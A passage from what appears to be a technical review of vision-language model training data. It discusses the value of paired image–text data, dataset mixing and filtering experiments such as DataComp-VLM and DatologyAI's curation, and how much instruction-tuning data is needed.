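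The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the second study kept the amount of caption data constant and changed only the amount of earlier text. Its result is therefore another sign that text improves scores on image tasks. The caption data was 2.8 billion tokens, or under 4 million images at 729 tokens each. When the models were trained from scratch on only 28 billion tokens in total, adding more images lowered both image and text scores, presumably because a model that has barely learned language can't learn much from captions.

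Han and colleagues ran a cleaner test of training order by giving every model the same amount of each kind of data: 500 billion tokens of text, 250 billion for describing images and 250 billion for generating them. On image tasks, training on all three together beat training on them one after another in any of the six possible orders. Holding back 12.5% of the earlier data to mix into later stages helped sequential training only slightly.

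They also looked for a reason in the models' internals. Each model trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then on the same amount of image data. Models that had trained on more text showed weaker activity in the part of the network reserved for images and gave less attention to the image tokens when writing descriptions. A strong language model can often guess the answer from the question, so training does less to make it learn from the picture. Plain text may therefore raise benchmark scores while making the model learn less from its image–text pairs, though the team didn't measure how much accuracy is lost as a result.

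### Skills that only pairs can teach

Unlike these studies, Ma and Narayanan isolated the value of pairing itself, in three classification tasks. They split what a model can learn into four parts: information that either input gives on its own, information only the first gives, information only the second gives, and information that appears only when both are present, which they call synergy.

In their simplest task, each of the four parts corresponds to one digit of the answer. The model gets an image of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken digits, and has to produce four digits. The first comes from the image, the second from the recording, and the third from either, since they agree. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of one digit from the image and one from the recording. A model given only the image or only the recording learns nothing about the fourth digit.

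They model the loss as a constant plus four terms, one for each part. Each term falls with the data that can teach it:

L = E + L_R(D₁ + κD₂) + L_U1(D₁) + L_U2(D₂) + L_S(n_p)

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of examples that contain each input, κ is the usefulness of the second input relative to the first, and n_p is the number of pairs. Only n_p appears in the synergy term. In the experiments, extra unpaired examples reduced the first three terms but not the fourth. When the team fitted the law to runs with less than half the data paired and used it to predict fully paired runs, the best version's predictions were off by 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best of the older laws they adapted.

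How much pairs matter depends on the task:

- In NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence comparing two photographs is true, the sentence alone and the photographs alone both left the model at chance, and no amount of unpaired data helped.
- In VQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs, synergy made up only about 6% of what the model could learn, and the question text alone provided nearly 90%. Common questions have common answers, so a model can do fairly well without the picture. Accuracy still rose from 37% with no pairs to 42% with 4,000 pairs and 49% when all the data was paired.

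Pairs also made the unpaired data more useful. In VQA, 124,000 extra questions without images lowered the loss by 0.92 when the model had 128 pairs, and by 1.20 when it had 4,000. A model trained only on separate images and questions never had to combine them, so it did badly on tests that included both.

Synergy improved only past a threshold. In the digit task, it stayed at chance until the model had at least 2,900 pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. In NLVR2, the typical threshold was about 2,550 pairs. Synergy also depended on when the pairs appeared in training. When they came first, the model learned to combine the digits and then forgot how. The synergy loss fell by 0.15 when the pairs came last, compared with 0.60 when they were spread through training.

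These thresholds are low partly because two of the three models built on earlier image–text training. The VQA model used image and text vectors from CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs, and the NLVR2 model was already a trained image–text network. The models were also small, with at most 210 million parameters, and all of them predicted labels. Ma and Narayanan did not test generative pretraining, where the model learns to predict the caption. Some skills should still need pairs in larger or generative models, since that finding follows from the task, but the thresholds may differ.

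### The best share of pairs when they cost more

Pairs usually cost more than a separate image and a separate text. Ma and Narayanan used their law to find the best share of pairs when a pair costs one, two or three times as much as one unpaired example of each kind. The condition for the best share is easy to derive. Let v₁ and v₂ be the reductions in loss from one more image and one more text, and v_p the further reduction from having them belong together. For the price of one pair, φ, a developer could buy φ unpaired images and φ unpaired texts instead. Buying pairs is the better choice as long as

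v₁ + v₂ + v_p > φ·(v₁ + v₂), or v_p > (φ − 1)·(v₁ + v₂)

If pairs cost nothing extra, φ is 1 and the developer should pair everything. If pairs cost three times as much, pairing has to be worth at least twice as much as the image and text are worth separately. For NLVR2, v₁ and v₂ are close to zero, so the best share of pairs is 100% at every price. For the digits and VQA, the best share is well below 100% when pairs cost two or three times as much.

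The best plan also changes as data accumulates, because unpaired data becomes less useful once the model has learned what one type of input can teach. In the digit task, adding 24,000 unpaired images or recordings to a set of 8,000 cut the loss from 1.26 to 1.10, but adding the same proportion to a set of 32,000 hardly changed it. A developer with trillions of text tokens and few pairs is probably near that point for many skills, so it could be worth paying a high price for pairs for the skills that require them.

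### Images without captions

A model can learn from uncaptioned photographs by predicting or drawing them, but this seems to help little with answering questions about images. When Han and colleagues added up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data to a fixed 50 billion tokens of data for describing images, scores on image questions fluctuated without a clear trend. In a controlled test with computer-drawn objects, they removed a color or a shape from the examples for describing images but kept it in the examples for drawing them. The models could not answer questions about the missing color or shape. Once the researchers added the missing examples, though, these models learned to answer such questions faster than models that had never encountered that color or shape. So learning to draw may reduce the number of pairs a model needs later, even if it can't replace them.

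Unpaired data can also improve models that handle only one kind of input. *Better Together* (2025) trains a single network on separate collections of images and text, and reports consistent gains over training on one kind alone. Those gains help a classifier, but a vision-language model must also connect images to words.

Connecting an image encoder to a text encoder may take few image–text pairs. In *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) started with an image encoder trained only on images and a text encoder trained only on text. They relied on the idea that such encoders represent the world in similar ways, so that one rotation can turn the image encoder's vectors into the text encoder's. To train the text encoder, they had a language model write two descriptions of an imagined photograph for each of 10 million Wikipedia sentences. The encoder learned to give each sentence and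 its descriptions similar vectors. It matched the image encoder better than any of the 30 language models they tested, the largest of which has 284 billion parameters.

They then trained a language model to turn the text vectors back into captions. To caption a photograph, they applied the rotation to its vector and fed the result to this model. They used image–text pairs only to fit the rotation and, in a few hundred cases, to choose the settings. On COCO, a standard test that scores captions by their similarity to human ones, the system scored 66.4 with 29,000 pairs and 93.0 with 83,000 pairs from COCO. The best earlier system without pairs scored 54.9. BLIP-2, which trained on 129 million pairs and then on COCO's, scored 145.8.

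Adding more pairs can improve the method only up to a limit. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a text encoder can match only the part of an image encoder's output that is predictable from text. For example, if captions never mention the color of a wall, the model can't learn to report it from text alone.

The approach did best on data that few people have described. Given 10 pairs, it scored 66.2 on open-ended questions about physical simulations, compared with 51.3 for the best open vision-language models fine-tuned on the same pairs. On photographs, those models, which had already trained on captioned images from across the web, scored far higher.

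## Experiments that change only the training dataset

Some experiments hold the amount of training data constant and change only its content, whereas scaling-law experiments measure how much a model gains from more data. Researchers fix the model, training recipe, number of training tokens and tests, then train one copy of the model on each dataset. The copies therefore also use equal compute. If one copy beats another by more than the normal variation between runs on the same data, the researchers can attribute the difference to the dataset.

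The method comes from DataComp (2023), whose organisers fixed a pool of image–caption pairs, the training code and the compute for CLIP-style encoders. Entrants chose only which pairs to train on. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, AI agents work under the same rules on DataComp's smallest pool, which has 12.8 million pairs.

Researchers measure the value of better data either by the gain in score at equal compute or by the compute saved at an equal score. If a model trained on a better dataset matches a model four times its size trained on the same number of tokens, the better data cut the compute needed for that score by about a factor of four.

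The two main ways to improve a dataset without adding to it are filtering and mixing. Filtering removes individual examples that look poor, such as images with mismatched captions, which leaves less data. Mixing sets how much of the training comes from each kind of source, and changing the mix uses up some kinds faster than others.

### Mixing and filtering in DataComp-VLM

The DCVLM project, which ranked data above compute and architecture in its description, published its results in June 2026 as *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao et al., 2026). The team gathered 160 datasets into a pool of 6 trillion tokens of captions, interleaved documents, plain text and instruction data (the fine-tuning data described in the first section). Participants choose data from the pool to train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. The team then scores the models on up to 52 benchmarks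 in nine domains.

Changing the mix of training data affected performance, but filtering the data did not. Models trained mostly on instruction data improved faster with scale than models trained mostly on captions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of the recommended mixture, DCVLM-Baseline, scored 63.6% on 33 core tests. That was 5.4 points higher than a model trained on FineVision, an earlier open collection of instruction data.

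The lead was much smaller at a smaller scale. mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, the page that documents one of the released models, compares two models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens:

| Type of test | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| Reading text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
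| Visual detail | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |
| Average of the 33 core tests | 50.6 | 51.7 | +1.1 |

The new mixture's lead grew from 1.1 to 5.4 points as compute grew about 32-fold. At the smaller scale, a six-point loss in reading text and charts mostly offset its seven-point gain in general understanding.

DCVLM-Baseline is 70% instruction data, 15% plain text, 10% captions and 5% interleaved documents. FineVision is entirely instruction data, so its worse performance suggests, if anything, that instruction data works better with some text and captions alongside it. The evidence for favouring instruction data over captions comes from the comparison between mixtures drawn from the pool, not from this result.

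Surprisingly, filtering didn't help, although it had helped a lot in the original DataComp. The most likely reason is that DataComp's pool came almost straight from the web, whereas the creators of many of the 160 datasets had already cleaned them.

Filtering can also stop helping as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens of text from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on each for different lengths of time. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the tokens. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst loss. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample, presumably because they could learn from its poor text without confusing it with the good. Even adding documents with their words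 in random order eventually helped.

Mohri and colleagues predict that training on an unfiltered Common Crawl of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is 20 times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI projected for 2028, so filtering text should remain useful for some time. Mohri and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that larger compute budgets also favor looser filters for vision-language models.

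This effect probably doesn't explain the DataComp-VLM result. It arises when a developer has more compute than data, and the largest DataComp-VLM budget is a thirtieth of the pool. With so much data to choose from, removing poor examples should have had no downside, so the result again suggests that few poor examples remained.

### DatologyAI's pipeline

A gain much larger than 5.4 points came from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (May 2026), its team started with the roughly 10 million single-image examples in MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of instruction data, and trained models on 25 billion tokens of either the original or a curated version. The curation had four steps:

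1. Deduplication removed repeated images and texts, which are common because MAmmoTH-VL merges many overlapping public datasets.
2. Rebalancing changed the mixture to cover more kinds of images and text more evenly.
3. Filtering judged each image together with its text and dropped malformed or uninformative examples, while trying to keep rare but useful ones.
4. Generation added synthetic examples, some to broaden the collection in general and some to teach selected skills.

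The team outlines these steps without giving the amounts removed or added. It reports results only for the whole pipeline, so outsiders can't tell which step contributed most. The generated examples are also new data, so the experiment does more than make better use of the old collection.

Every model combined a ready-made image encoder with a Qwen3 language model from Alibaba and had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. The team trained three copies in each setting, after removing the 0.19% of documents that matched a test question in both image and text.

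The table gives average scores on 20 public benchmarks. Four are grounding tests, in which the model has to mark where an object is in the picture, and the table separates these from the other 16.

| Parameters | Original data | Curated data | Gain on all 20 | Gain on the 4 grounding tests | Gain on the other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 48.9 | 61.9 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 |
| 2 billion | 53.8 | 65.5 | 11.7 | 33.9 | 6.2 |
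| 4 billion | 54.7 | 68.7 | 14.0 | 45.7 | 6.0 |

The smallest curated model beat the largest uncurated one by seven points, so curation helped more than a fourfold increase in compute. But the four grounding tests accounted for 58% of the gain at 2 billion parameters and 65% at 4 billion. On the other 16 tests, the average gain was about half the average across all 20, and it was smaller for the larger models.

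Curation improved grounding mainly by making the boxes more accurate, since the 2-billion-parameter model trained on uncurated data could already usually find the object. On three tests that require drawing a box around an object described in words, that model put the centre of its box inside the right object 70% of the time, but only 15% of its boxes closely matched the correct one. Curation raised these figures to 91% and 70%. It also reduced the standard deviation between training runs on one of these tests from 11.5 points to 0.7.

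Some of the gain came from preparing for the tests. The team used the formats of 11 of the 20 tests to design the mixture or the synthetic examples, and scores on those tests rose by 15.4 points. Scores on the other nine rose by 7.2 points, with some improvement on every test. One of the nine, BLINK, requires comparing several images, and its scores rose by 3.1 points although each training example had only one image. The 7.2-point gain is a better guide to how much curation improves skills that nobody targeted.

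The team also trained the 2-billion-parameter models on longer token sequences and reported that the gain held, at 11.7 points for 4,096 tokens, 10.3 for 8,192 and 11.9 for 16,384. Without the grounding tests, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 3.6 and then 3.1 as the sequences got longer. The overall gain stayed high because the uncurated model almost lost the ability to draw boxes at the longer lengths.

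Outside the benchmarks, AI agents asked the models about 1,100 open-ended questions, and people checked the reported results. On 67 questions about recognising things such as car makes, bird species and the character on a cake, the curated model did better than the uncurated one on 44 and worse on none. On 15 questions about something absent from the picture, it did better on seven and worse on four, but 15 questions are too few to establish much.

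### Comparison with released models

DatologyAI compared its curated model with InternVL3.5-2B, a released model of about the same size. The curated model scored 9.9 points higher. It also used about 17 times less compute in the vision-language stage, because it trained on 25 billion tokens and InternVL3.5-2B trained on 381 billion. However, InternVL3.5-2B is unusually poor at grounding. It scored 22 on a box-drawing test where its predecessor scored 49 and its own 4-billion-parameter version scored 78. On the 16 tests without grounding, the curated model led by only 1.1 points.

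The comparison with Qwen3-VL-2B is more convincing because that model is good at grounding. On these benchmarks it scored only 1.8 points above the curated model, or 2 points without the grounding tests, despite training with about 87 times the compute (2.17 trillion tokens versus 25 billion). Qwen3-VL-2B also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Captions or questions

In *Caption First, VQA Second*, Zou, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that the amount of knowledge in the training data limits the scaling of vision-language models, and that it matters little whether the data takes the form of captions or questions. Most of the team work at vivo, a phone maker.

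One experiment compared three versions of a 100-billion-token training dataset, all with the same images, using a model of about 3 billion parameters. The ordinary mixture had 28% captions, 17% questions and answers, 40% plain text and 15% other data, such as grounding and operating a screen. In the caption-only version, a model wrote captions for the images in the question data, and these replaced the questions. In the third version, a model turned those new captions back into questions and answers.

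The average scores on nine public image benchmarks were 60.2 for the ordinary mixture, 59.7 for captions only and 60.5 for the rebuilt questions. On ten of the company's own image tests, the scores were 40.3, 40.4 and 38.9, in the same order. Zou and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a photograph of a dog running on grass. If the caption already mentions the dog, a question about which animal is running adds nothing.

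Some differences on individual benchmarks are larger than the averages. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice exam, the caption-only model's score fell from 75.1 to 70.0. Every version of the dataset also kept the 15% of other data, so even the caption-only model trained on some tasks in other formats.

In a second experiment, with 50 billion tokens, the team tried to put more knowledge into each example. A language model found pairs of related pictures and wrote one caption comparing the pictures in each pair. The team also tried long descriptions of groups of three or more images.

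| What replaced the original data | Nine public image tests | Ten in-house image tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original captions and questions) | 59.3 | 39.7 |
| Comparative captions instead of captions and questions | 59.2 | 41.6 |
| Long group descriptions instead of captions and questions | 57.2 | 37.8 |
| Comparative captions instead of captions, questions kept | 60.2 | 44.0 |

The best version kept the original questions and beat the version without them by 1.1 points on the public tests and 2.4 on the in-house tests. This is some evidence against the claim that questions add little beyond captions.

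The link to knowledge is also weaker than Zou and colleagues suggest. They define the knowledge density of an example as the number of distinct objects, attributes, relations and facts that a language model can extract from its text. The comparative captions averaged 32 of these elements, compared with 22 for the original data. But each comparative caption covers two pictures, so it has only 16 elements per picture, fewer than the original data. The improvement might come from the comparison itself or from the quality of the new captions.

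The team ran one model size and gave a single score for each setting, so small differences may be noise. On their information-extraction test, the ordinary mixture scored 74.7 after 50 billion tokens and 42.9 after 100 billion, a drop that is hard to explain as an effect of training. On the public tests, which look steadier, doubling the tokens raised the ordinary mixture from 59.3 to 60.2, and the comparative captions reached 60.2 with half the tokens. If these scores are accurate, the better captions helped as much as doubling the compute, but an experiment at a single model size can't show what limits scaling.

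Zou and colleagues' conclusion seems to clash with the advantage that Farina and colleagues found for instruction-heavy mixtures, but the two experiments change different things. Zou and colleagues kept the pictures and rewrote the text. A DataComp-VLM mixture with more instruction data also contains different pictures, because instruction datasets are full of charts, documents, screens and mathematics problems that are rarer in ordinary captioned images. The advantage of instruction data could therefore come from what it covers, in which case both results fit the view that coverage matters most.

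There is also a case that the format of the data matters. DataComp-VLM's benchmarks consist mostly of questions, and the released 2-billion-parameter model was tested on them straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning. A model trained mostly on captions would have had less practice at answering questions, even if its training had covered the same content. Questions also made up only 17% of Zou and colleagues' ordinary mixture, so removing them was a small change compared with the difference between a caption-heavy and an instruction-heavy mixture.

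A direct test would be to write captions for the images in DCVLM-Baseline's instruction data, then train one 8-billion-parameter model on the captions and another on the original questions and answers. If the caption-trained model did as well, developers could replace costly questions and answers with machine-written captions of well-chosen images. If it did worse, the supply of good questions would matter separately from the choice of images.

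### Badly used data and missing data

Better mixing makes fuller use of data that developers already have, so a gain from it doesn't show that data is scarce. All entrants in DataComp-VLM draw on the same 6 trillion tokens and train on at most 200 billion, so each mixture leaves at least 29 of every 30 tokens unused. With this much data left over, the experiment can't detect a data limit in the pool as a whole.

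Instruction data could still be scarce. A developer who wants 70% instruction data for a 200-billion-token run needs 140 billion tokens of it. The DataComp-VLM models split each image into up to 12 tiles plus a thumbnail. At the usual 256 tokens per tile, FineVision's 17 million images come to 4 to 57 billion tokens. Including the answers but not the questions, FineVision holds roughly 14 to 66 billion tokens.

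If the 8-billion-parameter FineVision model also trained on 200 billion tokens, it saw the whole collection between 3 and 14 times, while the 25-billion-token run needed at most two passes. Repeated images lose value quickly, so the growth of DCVLM-Baseline's lead from 1.1 to 5.4 points may partly reflect FineVision running out of new examples. That would be evidence of a real data shortage, at least for anyone who relies on a single open collection. An experiment could test this by keeping the mixture fixed and varying only the number of unique instruction examples.

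If mixes heavy in instruction data also work best at larger scales, demand for that data will grow quickly. A run with as many vision-language tokens as Qwen3-VL, at 70% instruction data, would need about 1.5 trillion instruction tokens, over 20 times the upper estimate of FineVision's size. Improving the mix can therefore shift the shortage to instruction data, which is the hardest kind to make.

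DatologyAI's experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing data from that of poor use of existing data. MAmmoTH-VL already included grounding examples, but models trained on it still drew poor bounding boxes. It may have had too few good examples, and the generated ones supplied more. Or duplicates and sloppy annotations may have kept the models from learning from the good examples, and removing them was enough. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate runs for each step of the pipeline.

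### Small models and frontier models

The largest run in these experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, using about 10^22 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten thousand times higher. It is uncertain whether the datasets would rank in the same order at that scale.

LAION's *Announcing DataComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.9 between small and large encoders in the original DataComp, so a dataset that performed best at a small scale usually performed best at a large one. That result covers only filtered web pairs and accuracy on ImageNet. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments on text, the ranking reversed, and the dataset that was worst for small models was best for large ones.

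Results for vision-language models differ on whether better data helps more at larger scale. In Farina and colleagues' experiments, DCVLM-Baseline's lead over FineVision grew with scale, while DatologyAI's gain from curation on tasks other than grounding shrank from 8.3 to 6.0 points as the model grew from 1 to 4 billion parameters. These results need not conflict, because DatologyAI kept the number of training tokens fixed as the models grew, while Farina and colleagues increased both. Curation may help less as models get larger, but longer training runs may require more varied data.

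All these comparisons also leave out most of the training. DatologyAI counts only the compute of the vision-language stage, although its models start from language models already trained on text. According to Zou and colleagues, Qwen3, the language model in both DatologyAI's 2-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-VL-2B, was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. If the 1.7-billion-parameter version was trained on all of them, that took about 3.7×10^23 FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute that DatologyAI added. With text pretraining included, Qwen3-VL-2B used about 7% more compute than the curated model, compared with 87 times as much when only the vision-language stage is counted. Counting only that stage is fair for comparing two ways of adding vision to the same language model, but it doesn't show whether curation could replace the text pretraining.

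Leading developers also start from better data than MAmmoTH-VL or FineVision, because they have private collections and do their own filtering and mixing. A pipeline that adds 12 points to an open dataset would probably add less to theirs. DatologyAI compared its model with Qwen3-VL-2B but had no access to that model's training data, so it is unknown how much Alibaba would gain from the same pipeline.

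## Experiments on the amount and quality of fine-tuning data

The best mixture in DataComp-VLM was 70% instruction data, so a shortage of that data could hold back even a developer with plenty of captions and text. Experiments on whether such a shortage exists seem to contradict each other. Some teams report large gains from bigger collections, while others discard 80% or 90% of a collection and lose almost no performance.

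### The case for a shortage

Much of the early fine-tuning data came from models rather than people. When Zhiyang Xu and colleagues released Vision-Flan in 2024, they attributed some of the failures of earlier models to errors and bias in examples that GPT-4 had written. Vision-Flan instead has 1.66 million examples from 187 human-labelled tasks, which draw on 101 academic datasets and have instructions written by experts. Later studies use a version with about 186,000 examples, or about 1,000 per task.

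FineVision is much larger, at 24 million examples. Wiedmann and colleagues compared it with three earlier open collections by training a 460-million-parameter model on each and averaging the scores on 11 tests. They also counted the training images that nearly match an image in one of 66 public tests, and retrained the models without those images.

| Collection | Images | Examples | FineVision's lead | Images that match a test image | Score lost without them |
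|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 24.3 million | – | 1.02% | 1.6 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 7.1 million | 5.1 points | 2.29% | 3.7 points |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 1.8 million | 12.7 points | 3.05% | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 3.9 million | 14.3 points | 2.15% | 2.7 points |

Leaked test images don't explain FineVision's lead. Its model lost the least performance when the team removed them, so the lead grew to about 7 points over Cambrian-7M, 14 over The Cauldron and 15 over LLaVA-OneVision. However, the method for finding leaked images can match two charts that share a template but show different numbers, so some of the removed images were probably not leaks.

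Every model trained for 20,000 steps, a little more than one pass over FineVision. At the same rate, training would make about nine passes over The Cauldron's images and about three over Cambrian-7M's. The model trained on FineVision trailed the others for the first few thousand steps and took the lead after roughly one epoch. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute the slow start to tasks that the other collections lack. The pattern could also reflect a shortage of new examples in the smaller collections, since models trained on them did at least as well until they had to repeat data.

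FineVision has three times as many images as Cambrian-7M, but by one measure they don't cover a wider range. The team measured how many independent directions the images' vectors spread over and got 359 for FineVision and 360 for Cambrian-7M. FineVision's images are spread more evenly across those directions, so common subjects crowd out rare ones less. The vectors came from a network that detects copied images, so this is only a rough measure of subject matter.

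Dong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision Language Model Training via High Quality Data Curation*, describe how ByteDance trained SAIL-VL, a family of models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They write that public instruction data is abundant but "high-quality training data is still scarce".

### Small subsets that nearly match the full set

The case against a shortage of high-quality data comes from data selection, in which researchers score every example in a collection, train on the best few and compare the result with training on everything. Three recent methods score the examples in quite different ways.

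Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *ICONS*, estimate how much each example helps on particular tests. They briefly train a model on a random 5% of the data, then compute each example's gradient, the direction in which it would push the model's parameters. If that direction is close to the gradient for sample questions from a test, the example should lower the loss on that test:

influence of example z on test question z′ ∝ ⟨∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

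The method then counts how many of ten tests rank each example in their top 20%, and keeps the examples with the highest counts. Calculating a gradient for every example takes a lot of compute.

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ScalSelect*, select examples without any training. They run each example through the first layer of the language model, find the parts of the image that receive the most attention from the words of the question, and average them into one vector. They then find the directions that account for 90% of the variation among these vectors and keep the examples that contribute most to them. Nine directions were enough for 625,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data.

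Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, look for examples in which the question changes the judgment of the answer. They ask an existing model whether an answer is valid, once with the question and once with only the image, and compute

score = log [ P(yes | image, question, answer) / P(yes | image, answer) ]

An example passes if the question raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "no". About 60% of examples pass. The method keeps the lowest-scoring of these, on the theory that a high score means the question is easy and a model could answer it without looking closely.

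All three teams mostly fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the score from the full collection. The last column divides the drop in score from using a random subset by the number of halvings needed to reach that subset's size.

| Collection and full size | Method | Share kept | Chosen subset | Random subset | Random loss per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
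| LLaVA-1.5 data, 625,000 | ScalSelect | 16% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 1.6 |
| LRV-Instruction, 180,000 | ScalSelect | 16% | 97.5% | 93.1% | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 data, 665,000 | ICONS | 20% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.8 |
| Cambrian-7M, 7.1 million | ICONS | 20% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 2.0 |
| Vision-Flan, 186,000 | ICONS | 20% | 99.8% | 91.6% | 3.6 |
| Vision-Flan, 186,000 | Sun and colleagues | 10% | 103.5% | 95.3% | 1.4 |
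| The Cauldron, sample of 100,000 | Sun and colleagues | 10% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 5.0 |
| The Cauldron, sample of 100,000 | Sun and colleagues | 50% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 8.3 |

The random subsets are better evidence of redundancy than the carefully chosen ones. A model fine-tuned on a random fifth of Cambrian-7M still gets 95% of the full dataset's score. Results from a carefully chosen subset show that some examples are worth more than others. Good examples could still be scarce, because a developer needs the whole pool to find the good fifth. A developer who had collected only a fifth as much data would have gotten the same result as the random subset.

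The percentages also make small subsets look more effective than they are, because the scores include what the model could already do and what it would get by guessing. POPE, for instance, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so guessing gives a score of 50%. In the ScalSelect experiments, training on a random 16% of the data instead of the full set lowered the score by only 0.3 points on POPE but by 6 points on the English version of MMBench, where training on the full set gave a score of 64.

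### Why the best result is weaker than it looks

The 103.5% in the table means that training on the chosen tenth of Vision-Flan gave better results on average than training on all of it. This is mostly due to how Sun and colleagues averaged the results. They divided each test score by the full-data score and took the mean of the ratios, so a small gain on a test with a very low score counts for a lot. On DocVQA and InfoVQA, which ask about documents and infographics, the model scored about 16% after training on all of Vision-Flan and 21% to 22% after training on the chosen tenth. These gains of five or six points count as 34% and 40%. On the other 11 scores, the chosen subset averages 97.4% of the full-data result, which is better than the random subset's 92.1% but still below the full set.

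One result similarly raises the ScalSelect average. The 16% subset that ScalSelect chose beat the full set by 11% on the reasoning part of MME, where the random subset beat it by 6%. Without that part, the average falls to 96.2% of the full set's performance for the chosen subset and 94.4% for the random one.

On The Cauldron, selection barely helped. Sun and colleagues compared eight approaches, and even with half of the data none got above 93.5%. They explain that many of The Cauldron's questions come from templates, and their method isn't designed to remove this kind of repetition. The sample was also small for such a varied collection, with 100,000 examples covering 50 datasets, or about 2,000 per dataset on average. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 examples raised the score as much as going from 10,000 to 50,000.

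The results also depend on the model being fine-tuned. When Sun and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, training on a selected tenth of Vision-Flan gave only 92.3% of the full-data score, the same as training on a random tenth. The larger model apparently benefited more from the full dataset.

More data did not help two Qwen3-VL models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. When Wu, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned them further on 100,000 examples, the models scored 104.0% and 102.4% of what they scored with all 625,000. Wu, Mao and colleagues suggest that capable models are more sensitive to redundant data. A simpler explanation is that the old public data made good models worse, so using less of it did less damage. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 with 100,000 examples and 66.0 with the full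 set. If the simpler explanation is right, stronger models need better examples than those they have already seen, rather than more of this data, and better examples are harder to get.

### Where the curve flattens

Wu, Mao and colleagues also varied the number of examples they selected, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

| Examples | Average, as a share of the full-data score | MMBench (English) | OCRBench |
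|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 57.8 | 18.1 |
| 100,000 | 97.9% | 59.2 | 19.4 |
| 200,000 | 98.7% | 61.1 | 19.5 |
| 300,000 | 99.7% | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| 400,000 | 101.2% | 65.3 | 19.8 |
| 625,000 (all) | 100% | 64.0 | 20.3 |

The average score barely changes after 100,000 examples, but the individual benchmarks differ. The MMBench score kept rising up to 400,000 examples, while the OCRBench score stayed between 19 and 20 from 100,000 onwards, far below the 66 to 77 of the Qwen3-VL models. The model still had a lot to learn about reading text, but more examples of the same kind barely helped. The OCRBench curve flattened because the extra data contained little new that was useful for this task. A curve can also flatten because a model has learned enough, so its shape alone doesn't show which happened.

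Training on the 60% of the data that ICONS selected also beat training on the full set, with 102% of the full-data score. The examples ICONS leaves out longest are those that got at most one vote even when 90% of the collection could qualify. They included matters of opinion ("Is the woman pretty?"), trivial questions such as whether a door is open, and repeated questions about the same picture. Removing some of these may help a model slightly, but a gain of 1% or 2% could be noise between runs.

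Selection changes the shape of these curves because the best examples are added first. Dong and colleagues instead plotted score against amount for whole collections, training the 2-billion-parameter SAIL-VL on 2 to 20 million examples and averaging the scores from 18 tests. They describe the curve as logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. The curve looks flat on an ordinary axis because each doubling needs twice as many new examples as the last, but it had not reached a ceiling. The four collections ranked in the same order at every size, with the team's own ahead of the three public ones.

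Two of their results give a rough slope. Fine-tuning on 2 million examples of their own instruction data gave a score of 61.9, and the final model scored 69.1 after 36.5 million examples in three stages. That is a gain of 7.2 points over 4.2 doublings, or about 1.7 points per doubling. The random subsets of Cambrian-7M in the earlier table imply a similar slope, with each doubling from 1.4 to 7 million examples raising the score by about 2%. The two literatures disagree less than their headline claims suggest, because in both, more examples of the same kind help a little and each further point takes more data than the one before.

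Even this slope probably overstates the value of new examples. The selection studies trained on each subset for one epoch, so a model with half the examples also got half the training. Some of its lower score could come from shorter training rather than less varied data.

Fine-tuning data affected SAIL-VL's final scores far more than captions did. Dong and colleagues increased the number of captioned images in the second stage of pretraining from about 8 million to 256 million, and the score after fine-tuning rose by well under one point. When they fine-tuned on a weaker public collection instead, the same increase raised the score by up to two points.

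### Quality is hard to measure

If good examples are scarce, a developer should be able to improve a collection by removing the bad ones. Wiedmann and colleagues tried this by having two Qwen models rate all 89 million question–answer turns in FineVision from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- formatting
- whether the answer addresses the question
- how much the question depends on the image
- how well the image supports the answer

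They trained models on the data that scored above various thresholds, on each of the four scales and on all four together. Models trained on the full collection generally did as well or better.

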